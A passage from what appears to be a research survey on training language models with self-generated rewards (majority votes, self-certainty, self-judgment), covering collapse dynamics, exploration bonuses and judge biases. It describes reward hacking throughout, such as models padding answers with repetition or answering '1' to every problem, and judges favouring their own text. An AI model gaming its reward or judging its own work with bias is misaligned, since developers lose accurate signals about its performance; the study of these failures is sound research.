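| 50 tokens, each with a probability of 80% | 0.000014 | −0.22 |
| 10 tokens, each with a probability of 80% | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| The 50 tokens, then 50 repeated tokens at 99% | 0.0000086 | −0.12 |

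Every extra token lowers the probability reward, so the model's answers became shorter until they were too brief to contain the reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes the length penalty, but with this reward the answers filled up with repetition, because the next word of a phrase the model is already repeating is very predictable and so raises the average. The same happened when the reward was low entropy averaged over tokens, because a repeated token has an entropy close to zero.

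Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass. Majority voting compares only final answers, so length and repetition do not affect it. Self-certainty, however, is another average over tokens, so padding with predictable text should raise it too. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that longer runs with self-certainty ended in overconfident repetition. They describe their version as rewarding likely text, so it may not be exactly the same reward.

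### Training on one problem at a time

To see how the reward affects individual problems, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH problems. Each copy trained on its problem 100 times, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the answer each copy gave under greedy decoding.

In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. In two runs a wrong answer became correct, and in one a correct answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. It usually was in the two runs that improved, but in the run that got worse it alternated between correct and wrong.

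They also trained on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Training on any one of the six changed the greedy answers to two other problems from wrong to correct. But both of those problems had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers knew that sharpening would help there. The experiment is good evidence that sharpening spreads from one problem to another. It does not show how often this helps, because they did not test whether the answer that had gone from correct to wrong would do so again.

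### Stability with few problems

Whether training collapses depends strongly on the number of training problems. He and colleagues used the majority-vote reward on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Over three repetitions, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. The stable runs repeated their problems far more often, since in 600 steps the model goes through 32 problems 600 times but through 16,384 only slightly more than once.

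The model also changed less when trained on fewer problems. Its KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that with 512. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that the number of problems matters because a change that pushes all answers the same way earns reward on every problem at once.

The small runs stayed stable even when almost every vote was wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which a clear majority of the original model's answers agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the correct answer, and the model's answers grew more consistent with each other. Its accuracy on two competition tests still rose.

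A model can remain stable on other problems and still get worse on the ones it trains on. This matters in test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained this way on AIME 2025, nearly all the votes were wrong, agreement approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

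Ye and colleagues report a less visible loss for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Training on majority votes hardly changed average accuracy, which went from 6.9% to 6.7%. Before training, the model solved seven of the problems at least once in 16 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved two problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28.

### Why accuracy can rise on wrong rewards

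Training a model on its own majority votes can make it more accurate than a vote by the original model. This could not happen if training only moved the model's answers to each problem towards the initial majority answer, as He and colleagues' theorem describes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% on AIME 2024 after training on its own votes on those problems, whereas a vote among 1,024 answers from the original model was right on 50.8%. Wilson and colleagues found the same effect on problems outside the training set. The original Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard MATH problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majorities had become correct, while only 4.4% of the correct majorities had become wrong.

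They attribute this to the problems sharing the same parameters. Each problem contributes a *gradient*, the direction in which its rewards push the parameters, and the update follows the sum of these gradients. In batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still raised the expected ground-truth reward on 82% of them.

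Wrong votes then matter mainly if their errors push in the same direction. Let $R$ be the size of the sideways push from wrong votes, relative to the update that correct rewards would give. If the errors and the correct gradients are typically the same size, the result simplifies to

$$R^2\approx f\cdot\frac{1+(fB-1)\,\rho_{\mathrm{error}}}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_{\mathrm{true}}}$$

where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $f$ is the share with a wrong vote. The two values of $\rho$ measure how well the gradients of different problems line up, with zero meaning not at all. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong and $\rho_{\mathrm{true}}=0.02$, close to the measured value for this model. If the errors don't line up, $R$ is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If they line up as well as the correct gradients do, $R$ is 0.35 and then 0.31, so a larger batch barely helps.

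For majority votes, the measured errors aligned no better than those of a random reward. An experiment with deliberately added errors confirmed that their pattern matters more than their number. When the researchers reversed 20% of the ground-truth rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction, with a cosine of about 1 (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones). When they instead reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest wrong answers, again 20% of the total, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed by the same rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

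This explains early gains better than it explains long runs. The training results stop at step 20, and the errors of successive steps were already adding up slightly faster than random errors would. By then, ground-truth training had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on the 500-problem MATH test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. If a model starts to favour the answer 1 on every problem, its errors share a direction, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

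Some early gains don't seem to need any information from the reward at all. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same MATH test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for ground-truth rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The survey lists three competing explanations:

1. GRPO's cap on the size of each update, known as *clipping*, may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in program code, even when the rewards are random.
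2. The model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
3. Stronger models may simply suffer less from random rewards. On this view, the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy and teach it nothing about the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that the test prompt format can make the untrained model look worse than it is, so some of the apparent gain may only be adaptation to the format. In the same paper, random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers both helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its instruction-tuned version gained very little and Llama 3.1 8B eventually got worse.

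The dependence on the base model also appears with newer models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains for Qwen3-8B from rewards for incorrect answers, but none for Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. Chance differences in which answers were rewarded can't explain that, so the difference must come partly from the models.

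These results make the early success on Qwen2.5-Math-7B harder to interpret. Shafayat and colleagues doubled this model's accuracy with majority votes, but random rewards might have produced part of that improvement. Comparing the trained model with one trained on random rewards, using the same tests, is more informative than comparing it with the untrained model. Other models show smaller gains. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, majority votes raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average over nine tests from 28.0% to 30.9%, while ground-truth rewards raised it to 31.5%. The 30.9% comes from the best checkpoint before collapse, which they chose with labelled validation problems.

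### Using the time of collapse to compare models

If collapse comes later in models whose confidence is a better guide to correctness, its timing could help developers choose a model to train. He et al. define the *Model Collapse Step* as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary training on ground-truth rewards. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success in 256 attempts with its success in one.

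The test takes fairly little compute because settings that speed up collapse mostly preserved the ranking of the models. With a mini-batch size of 1, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring all of them took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training each one on ground-truth rewards.

The researchers say that the method needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the ground-truth reward, which requires them. A sudden jump in the training reward might serve as a substitute for reward accuracy, although they did not test this. The evidence for the prediction is also limited. Of the seven models, three collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 100, so much of the relationship may come from the difference between these two groups.

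### Larger models and runs that did not collapse

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, and leaving out the wrong labels stabilised training. Ye and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and extended some runs to ten passes over the data. When trained on majority votes, Qwen3-1.7B-Base eventually answered "1" to nearly every problem, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had done on DAPO.

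Larger models are not clearly less prone to collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on majority votes, it behaved much like the 7B model. It collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME. Ye and colleagues found that the same 14B model avoided an immediate collapse but still declined late in training. In He and colleagues' comparisons, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version. None of these long runs used a model above 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models.

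A model's prior training seems to matter more than its size. He and colleagues found that the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. Accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a model of the same size and family that had first been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, while a version also trained on example answers improved at first and collapsed later.

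Ye and colleagues prevented collapse without using correct answers. Their method still rewards agreement, but it blocks updates on the tokens of the final answer, so the reward affects only the reasoning before it. They had noticed that, under majority voting, the probabilities of answer tokens moved away from the original model's much faster than those of reasoning tokens. With these updates blocked, training stayed stable for all ten passes. A quarter of the normal update on answer tokens was also safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse.

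On Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 43.3% over nine tests, close to the 43.9% from ground-truth rewards and above the 41.4% from the best majority-vote checkpoint. On three competitions published after the model's release, where memorised answers are less likely to help, it averaged 3.3%, compared with 4.2% for ground-truth rewards and 2.2% for the majority-vote checkpoint. Blocking the answer tokens removes the easiest way to make all answers agree, but reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer still earns a reward.

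## How confidence, number of problems and exploration decide stability

A model that trains on its own majority votes is less likely to collapse if it starts out confident, trains on few problems, or is rewarded partly for varied answers, though none of these conditions makes its answers correct.

The single-problem theory explains only part of this. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues treats each problem separately, so it predicts that the model will settle on its initial majority answer to each one. It cannot explain why a model would answer 1 to everything, because 1 was not the initial majority answer on most problems. It also cannot explain why runs on 128 problems stay stable when runs on 512 don't, because adding problems would not affect the others if each were independent.

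In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding explains both observations with a small mathematical model in which the problems share a parameter.

### One problem with two answers

Suppose a problem has two answers, plus and minus, and the policy gives plus with probability $p$. Training adjusts the *logit* $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when plus is more likely. In each round, the policy answers three times and receives the majority-vote reward. A rewarded plus raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded minus lowers it in proportion to $p$.

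The average change depends on how often each answer wins the vote. A sample of plus loses only if both other samples are minus, so it wins with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A sample of minus wins with probability $1-p^2$. The difference between these is $2p-1$, and the average update, which Ding calls the drift, is

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The drift is zero at $p=50\%$ and 0.048 at 60%. It peaks at 0.096 when $p$ is about 79%, then falls to 0.043 at 95%. With three samples, GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by $\sqrt2$, and this changes the speed of training but not the shape of the curve.

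For one problem alone, this is ordinary sharpening towards whichever answer is ahead. Once problems share parameters, the location of the peak becomes important.

### Why undecided problems amplify a shared push

Ding's model has $N$ such problems, and the logit of problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects all of them. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preferred number, a formatting habit or a bias towards short answers. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ moves each answer. Ding calls $\lambda$ a coupling, meaning a link between problems, not the coupling between reward and policy discussed earlier.

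Suppose half the problems lean towards plus and the other half lean equally towards minus, so their pulls on $v$ cancel. Now suppose every logit happens to rise by 0.2, towards plus. The table shows the drift of one problem from each half before and after this shift.

| Starting probability of the favourite | Shift | Problem leaning to plus | Problem leaning to minus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
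| 60% | None | +0.048 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | +0.067 | −0.025 | +0.042 |
| 90% | None | +0.072 | −0.072 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | +0.064 | −0.080 | −0.016 |

At 60%, the shift moves the first problem closer to the peak of the drift and the second further from it. Their combined pull is now towards plus, so $v$ moves further in the same direction and the shift grows. At 90%, both problems are past the peak, so the shift weakens the first problem's pull and strengthens the second's, which pushes $v$ back. The boundary between the two cases is where the drift peaks, at $p=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}\approx 0.79$.

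### The critical number of problems

A shared shift can grow only until the model's confidence on the individual problems is high enough to damp it. Each $u_i$ changes only when problem $i$ comes up in training, so with more problems, the model takes more steps to become confident on each one. The shared parameter changes whichever problem comes up, so its speed does not depend on the number of problems.

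Let $a$ be the distance of each logit from zero, $w$ a small shift common to all of them, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Their average rates of change are

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$$

where $F'$ is the slope of the drift. The coupling appears squared because the problems act on $v$ with strength $\lambda$ and $v$ acts back on them with the same strength. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

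$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Adding this up from the starting logit $a_0$ to the peak of the drift, $F^\star=0.096$, gives the total growth of the shift on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a_0)}$$

The shift therefore grows by a factor of $e^\Lambda$ before the problems start to damp it. If it begins at a small random size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to change answers when $\delta e^\Lambda$ is around 1. The critical number of problems is then

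$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\,[F^\star/F(a_0)]}$$

For example, a starting logit of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62% and makes the logarithm in the denominator 0.514. In Ding's simulations, collapse began at a $\Lambda$ of about 2.6, where a random shift can grow about 13-fold. With these values, the critical number of problems is about 126 for a coupling of 0.2 and about 506 for a coupling of 0.1. These numbers are close to He and colleagues' 128 and 512, but this is not evidence for the theory, because the couplings are arbitrary and not fitted to any language model.

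### What the simulations confirm

Ding simulated this model with random sampling and real votes. At the start, the favourite answer was correct on 80% of the problems, and the favourites were split evenly between plus and minus. A run counted as collapsed if one answer ended as the favourite on more than three quarters of the problems.

With a coupling of 0.1 and a starting probability of 62%, the fitted threshold was 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its starting level with far fewer problems than that, but with far more, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to chance (50%). Near the threshold, runs with identical settings could have either outcome, depending on sampling noise early in the run.

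Raising the favourite's starting probability from 54% to 75% increased the threshold from 189 to 8,740 problems. When every problem started at 80% or above, no problem changed its favourite in any run, even with 16,384 problems. But when 30% of the problems started at 57% and the rest at 88%, runs still collapsed above about 14,700 problems.

The coupling affected the threshold about as much as the formula predicts. Reducing it from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 to 5,750 problems. Batch size had a much smaller effect, since a 16-fold increase only about doubled the threshold.

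Larger votes made the simulated loop more stable. With GRPO, going from 3 to 16 samples per problem raised the threshold from 548 problems to 1,557. He and colleagues found that a language model collapsed sooner with more samples, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two may be compatible. He et al. used about 17,000 problems, which may be far above any threshold, and a larger vote might speed up the collapse there. Ding also adjusted the learning rate so that training with larger votes ran at a similar speed.

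Ding suggests training first on problems the model is already confident about, or on small sets of problems, but did not test either idea. Shafayat and colleagues' runs on the easiest third of DAPO were stable, which is consistent with the first suggestion, but they were too short to rule out a later collapse.

### How shared learning can protect against collapse

Problems in a neural network can also affect each other in a way that helps stability. If training on one problem makes the model more confident in its current answers to the others, all of them leave the uncertain range sooner. Ding calls this a protective coupling. Including it changes the growth of the shared shift to

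$$\Lambda=\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a_0)}\cdot\frac{N k_u}{k_d+N k_s}$$

Here $k_u$ measures how strongly a step on one problem moves the other problems towards the same answer, and $k_s$ measures how strongly it moves each of them towards the answer the model currently gives most often for that problem. $k_d$ measures the remaining effect, which is on the trained problem alone. $\Lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of problems without protection, but levels off with it. If it levels off below about 2.6, adding problems never causes collapse.

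At a starting probability of 62%, the protective coupling needs to be only about a fifth as strong as the shared one. When it was a quarter as strong, no simulated run collapsed, even with 32,768 problems. But this coupling protects the currently favoured answer to each problem whether or not it is correct, so it can prevent collapse and still preserve every initial mistake.

### A small network and its unpredicted collapses

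Ding tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each network read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. The networks first trained briefly on correct labels, reaching between 82% and 92% accuracy, and then trained on their own majority votes.

One version removed the shared direction by design. It processed each question twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so anything that pushed both results the same way cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a shared parameter with at least as much influence as the network's normal response to training on a problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that a shared direction causes this kind of collapse, at least in small networks.

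The ordinary version behaved more like a language model. One such network did not collapse in any of six runs with 16 problems, but collapsed in all six runs with 512 or more.

Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Ding measured each network's couplings and starting confidence before self-training, then used them in a simulation. The simulation's prediction matched what most runs did in 71% of the 154 test conditions, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87% of the time, although much of this came from identifying the networks with no shared direction.

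The predicted probabilities of collapse were nearly always too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted that a shared shift would barely grow, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Part of the problem is that couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell to about a sixth of its initial value within one pass. But couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain why those networks collapsed more often than predicted.

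Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The measurements could help compare the risk of different set-ups, but they can't yet give a safe number of problems.

### A bonus for variety across problems

If collapse means giving every problem the same answer, an obvious remedy is to reward the model for using all the answers about equally often. Ding did this by adding a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled over each batch. The theory predicts that a bonus with a weight above one half always damps a shift towards one answer that is shared across problems.

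The bonus worked well in the simulations, where accuracy stayed at 78%. In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus. None of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of one half or more collapsed, but their accuracy still fell to about chance. These networks were confident and gave plus and minus about equally often, but their answers followed an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the sums. Suppressing the strongest shared direction had let another take over, which moved many answers together while keeping the totals balanced. A varied mix of answers across problems is therefore not enough to show that training has avoided collapse.

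### How much exploration one problem needs

A different kind of bonus keeps the policy from settling on a single answer to each problem. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) use *exploration* to mean anything added to the reward or the loss for this purpose, and they ask how strong it has to be.

Their simplest case has one problem with $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which they call the *agreement reward*. A second term pulls the policy towards giving all answers equal probability, with strength $c$. The logit of answer $i$ then changes at the rate

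$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

If all $n$ answers are equally likely and one gains a small advantage $\varepsilon$, the first term increases its logit at a rate of about $\varepsilon/n$ and the second reduces it at a rate of $c\varepsilon$. The advantage therefore grows when $c$ is below $1/n$. With ten answers, this lower boundary is 0.1.

The upper boundary concerns a policy that already has a favourite. Suppose the favourite has probability $M$ and the other answers share the rest equally. The two terms then balance when

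$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$. With ten answers, this is 0.278. If $c$ is higher than that, no favourite can persist.

Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting point. The table shows where the favourite ends up with ten answers.

| Strength of exploration | Favourite starts at 20% | Favourite starts at 40% |
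|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

Preventing collapse early takes less exploration than reversing it later, because a strength that keeps a policy spread out before it favours one answer may be too weak once it has a clear favourite. But above the upper boundary, this smoothing prevents collapse by making the model guess at random.

The boundaries also depend on the reward, so a setting tuned for one reward can fail with another. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, the boundaries are 0.088 and 0.243 for the agreement reward, but 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority-vote reward. The majority-vote figures hold for policies with one leading answer and all other answers equally likely.

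Hwang and Hwang tested the agreement reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 ten-option questions with single letters. They started with a collapsed model and slowly raised the strength of exploration. The model returned to varied answers at a strength of 0.243 in three runs and 0.240 in the fourth, almost exactly as predicted. When they started from varied answers and lowered the strength, the model collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, somewhat above the predicted 0.088.

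This test also showed the kind of shared collapse that Ding describes. In nine of ten runs that collapsed from a spread-out start at a fixed strength, the model ended with the same favourite letter on all 64 questions. The boundaries for a single problem predicted fairly well when the model would collapse, but not that it would choose one letter for every question.

### Why the place of the bonus matters in GRPO

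Free-form answers have no fixed list over which to spread the probability, so the exploration term can instead be a bonus for rare answers. In Hwang and Hwang's version, an answer that appears $k$ times in a group of $G$ samples gets a bonus of $-c\ln(k/G)$, where $c$ is the bonus strength. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, and the bonus can be added before or after this division.

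Suppose seven of eight samples agree and one differs. The table gives their advantages with the majority-vote reward and a bonus strength of 0.6.

| Bonus | Each of the seven common answers | The one rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Added before the division | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Added after the division | +0.23 | −1.62 |

If the bonus is added before the division, the rare answer has the higher total reward whenever $c\ln 7>1$, so the threshold for $c$ is 0.514. The size of the difference then hardly matters, because GRPO rescales it to the same advantage. If the bonus is added after the division, it has to overcome a penalty of 2.65, which requires a strength of 1.55 when the policy is already close to collapse. The threshold is 1.375 for a policy that still gives varied free-form answers. For groups of 8 to 64 samples, a bonus added after the division generally needs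 to be two to three times as strong to prevent collapse.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds its bonus to the reward before the division. It gives the largest bonus to rare answers that the model produced with little uncertainty, to avoid encouraging random mistakes. Hwang and Hwang's thresholds don't apply directly to this bonus because it also depends on uncertainty.

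### More correct answers in reserve, fewer on the first try

Hwang and Hwang tested their bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from the MATH-500 test for 200 steps, with eight answers per problem. They chose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer.

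Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems that started out undecided collapsed in the six runs. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division made little difference, and 62–77% collapsed. In runs with other bonus strengths, the first threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 and the second between 1.2 and 1.8, which fits the predictions.

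The table compares average accuracy. Pass@1 is the share of single answers that are correct, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32. In the last column, a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps picked the best of 32 new answers.

| Model | Pass@1 | Majority of 32 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on votes | 35.4% | 53.7% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
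| Votes alone | 48.1% | 50.4% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Bonus before the division | 36.5% | 51.8% | 71.0% | 56.9% |
| Bonus after the division | 48.7% | 50.0% | 57.2% | 52.8% |

Adding the bonus before the division raised pass@32 by 15 points and lowered pass@1 by 12, compared with training on votes alone. A developer who can check many answers would therefore prefer the model trained with the bonus, while a user who reads only one answer would prefer the model trained on votes alone.

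But that developer might do even better with the original model. Its pass@32 was 11 points higher than that of the model trained with the bonus, and the judge also chose correct answers more often. On these problems, the bonus mainly reduced the damage from training on votes and gained almost nothing in single-answer accuracy. The selected problems were unfavourable to voting, so training with the bonus may compare better on an ordinary set.

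Stronger bonuses clearly hurt performance. With a bonus of 0.8 before the division, one of three runs stopped producing answers in the required format, and the other two averaged 24.3% pass@1.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

The accuracy of the majority answer hardly changed in any of these runs. Hwang and Hwang help explain this by proving that exploration cannot change the order of the answers if it treats them all alike.

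Under a rule that treats all answers alike, a correct answer that starts at 30% can never catch up with a wrong one that starts at 40%. If the two were ever equally likely, the rule would give them identical updates, so they would stay equal from then on. The equations also determine the past, so the two would have been equal at the start as well, which contradicts their starting values.

The proof covers all the bonuses in Hwang and Hwang's experiments, with or without GRPO's division. Such a bonus can keep the correct answer probable enough for a later check to find it, but can't make the policy prefer that answer. That requires a reward that depends on the content of the answers as well as how often they occur, as it does when running a program exposes a common mistake.

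The result describes average updates to a single problem with its own parameters. In real training, sampling noise and shared parameters can change the order, and some wrong majorities became correct in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Shared parameters can also shift a correct majority towards a wrong answer, as in Ding's collapsing runs. There is no reason to expect exploration alone to correct more majorities than it makes wrong.

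### KL penalties and temperature

A KL penalty acts partly like exploration, because it discourages the policy from giving up answers that the reference policy would produce. But GRPO divides only the rewards by their standard deviation, not the penalty. If 8 of 16 samples match the majority, the standard deviation is 0.5. If 15 match, it is 0.24, and the division makes the reward differences about twice as large relative to the penalty. The penalty therefore has less influence as the policy approaches collapse. Dividing the penalty by the same standard deviation, or not dividing the rewards, would avoid this.

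The usual penalties are also very weak. Hwang and Hwang calculate lower boundaries for smoothing with the majority-vote reward, and note that the strength used in Zuo and colleagues' code, 0.001, is less than 1/300 of these. The comparison is rough, because the penalty in the code works on tokens and pulls towards the original model instead of equal probabilities. But it fits He and colleagues' observation that a penalty five times as strong delayed collapse only briefly. A much stronger penalty could keep more alternatives available, but where the original model is biased towards a wrong answer, it would also help to preserve that bias.

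Raising the sampling temperature does even less on a single problem. Hwang and Hwang prove that if training uses the same temperature to sample answers and to calculate updates, changing the temperature alters how fast the sampled distribution moves but not the path it follows. With plain gradient updates, doubling the temperature makes the distribution move four times slower. In their simulations, 62 of 64 runs collapsed onto the same answer whatever the temperature.

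With many connected problems, a higher temperature can make collapse more likely, because it also makes the model less confident at the start. When Ding raised the temperature of one small Transformer from 1 to 3, the number of collapsed runs rose from 17 to 38 out of 42.

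## Systematic bias in judging one's own answers

A written self-judgment can steer a policy away from a wrong majority answer only if the judge responds to correctness more strongly than to other features of the text. Researchers have documented four other influences on the verdicts of language models:

- *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate text the judge wrote above equally good text from elsewhere.
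- *Length bias* is a tendency to favour longer answers, or shorter ones, whatever they contain.
- *Position bias* is a tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second.
- A preference for *plausible wording* raises the score of an answer that looks right because of its tone, layout or confidence, whether or not it is right.

These biases affect self-rewarding training differently. The model wrote all the answers it compares, so if self-preference adds the same 0.7 points to each, the ranking and GRPO's advantages stay the same. Self-preference distorts the update only if it raises some answers' scores more than others, for instance those in the model's most typical style. Position bias doesn't favour any kind of answer, so if the training program shuffles the order, the bias acts like random error and mainly slows learning. Length and wording, however, are properties of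 the answer itself, so the policy can learn to produce the ones that raise its score.

### Preference for one's own text

A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. To separate the two explanations, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The bias of model $j$ compares its ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of the same answer:

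$$\text{bias}_j=\text{average rank from the other judges}-\text{rank from model } j$$

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. All eight models had a positive bias, ranging from +0.32 to +2.94 and averaging +1.22. The table shows four of the models, with ranks calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Its rank for its own answer | Other judges' rank for that answer | Bias |
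|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |

Claude Opus 5 rated its own answers highly, but so did the other judges. Qwen 3.5 122B overrated its own answers, which nearly all the other judges placed near the bottom. Win rate alone would make Opus look the most biased and Qwen only modestly biased. Opus's measured bias had little room to be larger, though, because an answer that others rank second can rise by only one place.

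When the researchers revealed who had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as style or habits of reasoning, more than to the author's name. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference to the bias.

Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model that values a certain kind of evidence will include that evidence in its answers and reward it when judging, and doctors might agree with that preference. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' rankings.

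Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, so voting for it was a mistake. A judge that cannot solve a question may be unable to tell which answer is better, and will often vote for its own by chance. To measure how often this happens, they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival, and asked the judge again. They counted as self-preference only the difference between how often the judge voted for its own answer and how often it voted for the replacement.

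On a mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answer 32.9% of the time, but it voted for other models' worse answers slightly more often. Across all experiments, this kind of uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The unexplained part was much larger for some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 2.8 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. For open-ended tasks, the reference verdicts came from other language models, which may also be biased.

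The preference for one's own text is real, but older studies often exaggerated it. The other 89.6% also matters for self-rewarding training, because rewarding a wrong answer does the same damage whether the judge favoured its own answer or just missed the mistake.

### Length

A preference for longer answers can be correct, since they often contain more content. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, after accounting for the author, but this figure does not separate the effect of extra content from that of extra words.

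Adding words without content is a cleaner test of length bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded one of two answers to the same question and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padding, while five judges from 2026 penalized it, often rejecting better answers that they had preferred before it was added. Some of this penalty may be deserved, because padding can make an answer less clear.

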